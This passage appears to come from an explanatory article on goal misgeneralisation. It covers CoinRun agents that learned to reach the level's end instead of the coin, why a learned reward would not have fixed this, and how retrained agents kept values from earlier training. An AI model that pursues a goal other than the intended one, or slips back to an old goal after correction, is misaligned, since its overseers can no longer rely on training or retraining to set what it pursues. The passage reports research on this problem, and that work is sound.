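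Brown and Young also trained some agents on one goal and then on another. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first goal, even those irrelevant to the second. When the goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about what was new in the second goal.

### Whether a learned reward would have helped

Replacing CoinRun's reward with a learned one would not have fixed the original agents. A perfect reward model would have given them the same reward at every step as the true rule, so they would have been no more likely to learn to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level. An extra reward for approaching the coin would not have helped either, because in the training levels that also means going right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same optimal policies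 throughout training but lead to very different results elsewhere, training on one can produce a capable agent that pursues the other. The proof depends only on which policies are optimal, so it applies to both hand-specified and learned rewards.

An imperfect reward model could make things worse by confusing the coin with the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found indirect evidence that this could happen. Their agents had a second network, the critic, which learned to predict future reward. Tested on 950 images, it predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference. This evidence is indirect because predicting future reward is a different task from recognising success. But a reward model trained on the same levels would also have no data to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

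Retraining an agent in a new environment can correct its goal if the reward is still valid there. In levels where the coin has moved, an agent that runs past it earns nothing, so it learns to go to the coin. A hand-written reward works well in a video game, where the program can detect when the agent touches the coin. Where no such rule is available, a learned reward can take its place, as it did for Nair and colleagues' insertion robot.

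Brown and Young's results suggest that retraining may not fully correct an agent's goal. Their agents had a correct reward in the second stage of training but kept some of the values they had learned in the first. A retrained agent may therefore behave well in the environment where it was retrained but return to its old goal in a third environment.
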